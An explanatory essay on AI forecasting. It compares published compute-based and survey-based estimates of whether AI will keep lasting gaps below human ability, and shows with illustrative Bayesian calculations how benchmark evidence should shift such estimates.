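A forecast that puts the chance of a lasting gap at 70% means little unless the forecaster says which ability she means, which people AI would have to match, how much more effective compute it will get and whether new methods count. She might predict that after six more OOMs, counted from the leading models of December 2026, no AI system will run a small shop as profitably as the median experienced shopkeeper, even with training methods developed in the meantime. This is the step-by-step claim applied to one skill. If she ruled out new methods, she would be making the scale-only claim, and her probability should be higher.

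The likelihood also depends on whether the question is about a particular gap or any gap at all. Suppose ten abilities each have a 10% chance of staying below human level. If they are independent, the chance that at least one does is about 65% (1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65). If a single underlying ability determines all ten, the chance could be as low as 10%. Two people who agree on the odds for each ability can therefore still disagree widely about whether AI will have any lasting gap, because they disagree about how closely the abilities are linked.

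Few published forecasts fully settle how likely lasting gaps are. The closest are estimates of the compute needed to train very capable AI with a given year's methods.

### Kokotajlo's trillionfold question

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, imagined that computers became a trillion times faster in 2016 and that researchers had until the end of 2020 to use them. GPT-3's developer would have had 10^35 FLOP to train it instead of about 10^23. Kokotajlo gave a 90% chance that someone would build transformative AI in that scenario. His own reasoning led him to 99%, but he lowered the figure to allow for things he hadn't thought of and for people who disagreed with him.

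The estimate rests on five research programmes. Two are the giant language model and the game-playing agent. In the other three, researchers would evolve creatures on a virtual planet, search for engineering designs in very detailed simulators, or adjust rough copies of a scanned brain until one worked. He thought the brain copies were the least promising, but still gave them a more than 50% chance of working. If each programme had a 50% chance and they were independent, all five would fail only 3% of the time. But they probably aren't independent, because one missing idea about learning could make several of them fail. The virtual planet would also have to be a million times more efficient than real evolution, which Cotra estimated at 10^41 FLOP.

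AI could transform the world without matching people at everything, so the remaining 10% isn't his probability of a lasting gap. If the leading models are now near 10^30 FLOP by 2020 standards, 10^35 is five orders of magnitude away. New methods count to some extent, because his researchers could use the compute to search for better designs.

In a later comment, Kokotajlo gave about a 20% chance that the scaling laws would level off within the first six of the twelve OOMs. Effective compute has since grown by roughly six OOMs with no general levelling-off. But a good part of that growth came from better algorithms, so nobody knows how far GPT-3's original methods could have been scaled before levelling off.

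In the discussion of *Review of Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, one participant objects that the examples need nearly the whole compute budget, so a sceptic who finds them convincing should expect success near 10^35 FLOP, not with much less. Another replies that ruling out some possibilities should raise the probability of all the others. Suppose the sceptic gave a 5% chance to each of the twelve orders of magnitude (OOMs) and 40% to needing more than twelve. If she rules out needing more than twelve, each of the others rises to 8.3%, and the total for the first six rises from 30% to 50%. The reply is correct if she has learned only that twelve OOMs are enough. The objection seems stronger, though, because she has also learned which designs would work, and those designs need nearly all of that compute.

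In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, published in April, Kokotajlo (2026) moved his median forecast for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, and his colleague Eli Lifland moved his from early 2032 to mid-2030. An AI company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Kokotajlo moved his forecast partly because Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he cut his estimate of the 80% time horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

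### Cotra, Davidson and even odds

Cotra's 2020 distribution, which combined her biological anchors, had a median of roughly 10^35 FLOP. She therefore gave about a 50% chance that this much compute would be enough for transformative AI, while Kokotajlo gave 90%. He calculated that someone who gave 80% should expect transformative AI around 2040, instead of 2050 as Cotra did.

Davidson's 2023 median is ten times higher, at 10^36 FLOP, but he defines AGI as AI that can match professionals at every cognitive task. Assuming that AGI arrives by 2100, he also gave a probability of about 60% that AI would go from performing 20% of cognitive tasks to performing all of them in under five years, and about 40% that it would take longer. He described these probabilities as still very much in flux.

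*A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* argues for a lower median estimate of 10^32 FLOP for transformative AI with 2023 methods. That is equivalent to about 10^33.4 FLOP with 2020 methods, if algorithms became three times as efficient each year from 2020 to 2023. One reader thought four orders of magnitude beyond GPT-4 was a more reasonable guess. The leading models may now be close to that level.

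| Forecast | What AI has to do | OOMs beyond today's models | Chance that this is not enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, 2021 | Transform the world | 5 | 10% |
| Cotra, 2020 | Transform the world | 5 | 50% |
| *A compute-based framework for thinking about the future* | Transform the world | About 3.5 | 50% |
| Davidson, 2023 | Perform every cognitive task as well as a professional | 6 | 50% |

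In all these forecasts, later algorithms count as additional effective compute. Davidson's median therefore implies even odds that people will still be better than AI at some cognitive task after another millionfold increase in effective compute. His framework rules out a gap that never closes, whereas Cotra gave a 10% probability that all her anchors were much too low.

These odds need correcting because the forecasters chose their medians before anyone knew that 10^30 FLOP wouldn't be enough. If Cotra had put 10% of her probability below that level, she would now have to spread that 10% over the higher levels, raising her 50% to 56% (0.5/0.9). The correction is larger for optimists, who put more probability below 10^30. If Kokotajlo had put half of his there, his 10% would double to 20%.

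### Anthropic's forecast

Company leaders usually predict dates, and their wording can change how confident they sound. Redwood Research compared three versions of Anthropic's forecast of a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In a March 2025 blog post, the company said it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In the document it sent to the White House science office, it said only that they "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei's original essay gave 2026 only as the earliest date and added that "there are also ways it could take much longer".

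Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research assumed that Anthropic's forecast meant a probability of about 50%, and his own estimate was 6%. He will count the forecast as false if AI plainly can't do AI research, remote scientific work and most white-collar jobs by the start of July 2027.

Alongside his 6%, he gave such systems better than even odds within ten years, which is about twelve OOMs at 15-fold growth a year, so the 6% doesn't imply that he expects lasting gaps. He expects a long tail of skills that are hard to train, which might keep AI from matching people at everything for one to four years after it has fully automated engineering. On this view, the gaps last long enough to make Anthropic's date wrong, but they probably close.

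### What the surveys measured

One survey included a direct question about scaling. AAAI (2025), a report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, found that 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. According to The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*, 475 people took part, 67% from academia and 53% from North America. The question covered all current AI approaches, not only the language models mentioned in the headline.

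The 76% may be a share of far fewer than 475 people, because respondents chose which topics to answer. Only 31% answered the questions on embodied AI. Most of the percentages in the ethics chapter are multiples of 1/160, which suggests that about 160 people answered those questions. If a similar number answered on AGI, the 76% represents roughly 120 people, all of whom were interested enough to choose the topic.

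The survey answers fit a probability of about 70 to 80% that scaling alone fails. The 76% of people who said "unlikely" can't be read directly as that probability, because someone who thinks the chance of success is 2% and someone who thinks it is 30% could both give that answer. If the 76% gave scaling a 20% chance on average and everyone else gave it 70%, the overall average would be 32%. With 5% and 60% instead, it would be 18%. A respondent who expected ordinary research to supply what scaling lacks could also have answered "very unlikely".

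*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey that the Forecasting Research Institute ran from 20 April to 11 May. Its panel includes AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters (people with an unusually good record of predicting events). The institute defined AGI as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. It asked how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. The median expert said 80%, and so did the superforecasters. If this happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median year is 2047.

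The remaining 20% includes worlds where AI is good enough but costs six times as much as a person, where governments stop its development, and where the panel can't agree, so it isn't the experts' probability of a lasting gap. AI could also meet the standard while still being worse than people at cooking or at a tenth of each occupation's tasks.

*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* criticises the institute for asking panelists what other panelists will say instead of how likely an event is. A commenter defends the practice, saying that people may answer more honestly about others than about themselves. The AGI question has the same form. An expert who was sure AI would reach the standard by 2040, but expected her colleagues to keep disputing it, would have to give a later date than her own estimate.

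### Why a date is not a probability

Two experts could both expect AI to match humans in 2050 but disagree completely about whether gaps will last as effective compute grows. Suppose one expects effective compute to keep growing 15-fold a year, which would add about 28 orders of magnitude by then. She must think that some human advantage will survive an enormous amount of scaling. The other expects a chip shortage to limit growth to only eight orders of magnitude over the same period, and he thinks the remaining gaps are fairly small.

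The probability implied by the panel's answers therefore depends on how fast effective compute grows. Multiplying the medians gives roughly a 20% chance of AGI by 2039 and 40% by 2050, although the two medians may come from different people. If effective compute grows 15-fold a year, six more OOMs arrive around the end of 2031, when the chance of AGI is still below 20%, so the implied probability that AI falls short after six OOMs is above 80%. If growth slows to a quarter of an OOM a year, the same six OOMs arrive around 2050, and the probability is about 60%. The published results don't include the growth rates that panelists had in mind.

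Forecast dates for AGI also depend on which abilities the definition requires. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* argues that the widely used definition on the forecasting site Metaculus is both too strict and too lax. The definition includes robotics, which is lagging, so AI might meet it only after it can do remote jobs. But AI could also meet it before it has good judgement or can carry out long projects and come up with new scientific ideas, because the definition doesn't require these abilities.

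### Why informed people disagree

Wiblin lists four open questions that he thinks explain most of the disagreement between people who expect superintelligence around 2028 and people who expect it 15 to 25 years from now. Two of them are about lasting gaps. One is whether current models lack abilities that are very hard to train, such as learning from few examples or having original insights. The other is how much training on checkable tasks improves work that is hard to check, which nobody outside the AI companies knows. If it helps a lot, more of the same training might bring AI to human level at running a business. Otherwise, AI could become a superhuman programmer but remain a mediocre manager.

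His other two questions mostly affect how much the gaps would matter and how fast research would go. Automating AI research might require every skill a brilliant researcher has, or large numbers of fast but uneven AIs might be enough. Even full automation might not speed up research much if experiments have to wait for chips.

Experts are also less divided than their median answers suggest. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) attribute about half of the total variation in the panel's forecasts to disagreement between experts and half to each expert's own uncertainty. They also find that most of the forecasts fall far short of what AI company leaders predict.

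Incentives probably explain some of that difference. Staff at AI companies often own shares that would rise in value if people believed AGI was near, and people who already believe it are more likely to apply to work there. But incentives can't explain all of it, since Redwood Research knew of nobody at Anthropic besides Amodei and Clark with such short timelines, and their colleagues presumably own shares too. Kokotajlo reports that some company researchers he respects predict the same early dates in private as in public. He gives this only a little weight because many other researchers expect AGI later.

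Critics of scaling also have interests. LeCun has raised more than a billion dollars to build an alternative, and academics without a data centre have some reason to hope that new ideas will matter more than compute.

### How earlier forecasts did

The expert panel's forecast for AI time horizons already looks too low. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked panelists to forecast the longest 80% time horizon any model would reach by the end of the year. The median was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters, up from a baseline of 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed, METR estimated 3.1 hours for an early version of Claude Mythos, with more than seven months of the year left.

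People who extrapolated trends were also too cautious. In late 2025, Redwood Research calculated from METR's data that AI would reach a 50% horizon of 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours by the end of 2026. Mythos reached both by May.

Some forecasters have changed their minds quickly. Wiblin recalls that the programmer Andrej Karpathy called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and thought it would take a decade to make them work. Two months later, Karpathy wrote that the agents were transforming his profession. Wiblin had been preparing an explanation of why experts' timelines were getting longer, and calls it possibly the worst-timed thing he has published. As far as he could tell, the new agents arrived without any progress on continual learning or world models, which many people had described as necessary.

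Longer-range forecasts have moved the same way. 80,000 Hours describes a 2022 survey in which 33 superforecasters gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048, using the Metaculus definition. The 2026 superforecasters' answers imply about 40% by 2047. The definitions differ, so the comparison is only a rough sign of how much opinion has changed since ChatGPT.

Company leaders have erred in the other direction, by predicting progress too early. In early 2025, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Redwood Research judged that this hadn't come true on time, though it found the evidence complicated. By mid-2026, Anthropic reported that AI wrote about 80% of the code it merged. Amodei was right that AI's share would grow, but he was too early by at least several months, even for a company that makes the models.

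Nearly all the forecasts checked so far concern software or benchmarks, where training works best, so they don't show that experts are equally wrong about lasting gaps. If the Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same experts in 2025 when an AI would run a profitable café, they might turn out to have been too optimistic.

### Changing an estimate

New evidence should therefore change an estimate by an amount that depends on what kind of task AI has mastered. Suppose someone starts with a 40% probability that a particular gap will last. All the numbers in this example are illustrative, not measurements. Bayes' rule gives her new odds:

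$$\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}$$

G means that the gap will last and E is the new evidence. Her starting odds are 0.4 to 0.6, or 2 to 3.

AI now reaches human level on a benchmark that developers were training for. She thinks this had a 90% chance if the gap will close and a 60% chance if it will last, since targeted training can raise a score without fixing the underlying weakness. Multiplying her odds of a lasting gap by 0.6/0.9 gives 4 to 9, so her estimate falls to 31%.

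If AI instead reaches human level at a related skill that nobody trained it for, the evidence is much stronger. She gives this a 50% chance if the gap will close and a 10% chance if it will last, so her odds of a lasting gap fall to 2 to 15, or about 12%.

She should also decide in advance what to conclude if AI fails:

| What happens | Chance if the gap will last | Chance if it will close | New estimate |
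|---|---|---|---|
| AI masters the targeted benchmark | 60% | 90% | 31% |
| AI fails the targeted benchmark | 40% | 10% | 73% |
| AI masters the untrained skill | 10% | 50% | 12% |
| AI fails at the untrained skill | 90% | 50% | 55% |

Poor performance on a benchmark despite years of targeted training is strong evidence of a lasting gap, much stronger than failure at something nobody has tried to teach.

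Several benchmark successes are weaker evidence against a lasting gap if they share a cause. If AI systems succeeded on five targeted benchmarks and each success were independent evidence, a forecaster's estimate of the chance of a lasting gap would drop from 40% to 8%. But if all five successes came from developers getting better at training for tests, she would learn almost nothing new from the later ones, and her estimate should stay near 31%, where it stood after the first.

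In practice, she often won't know whether developers trained for a skill. If she thinks both are equally likely, success was 35% likely if the gap will last and 70% likely if it will close, so her estimate that the gap will last falls to 25%. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are an example, since OpenAI may have trained it on similar games.
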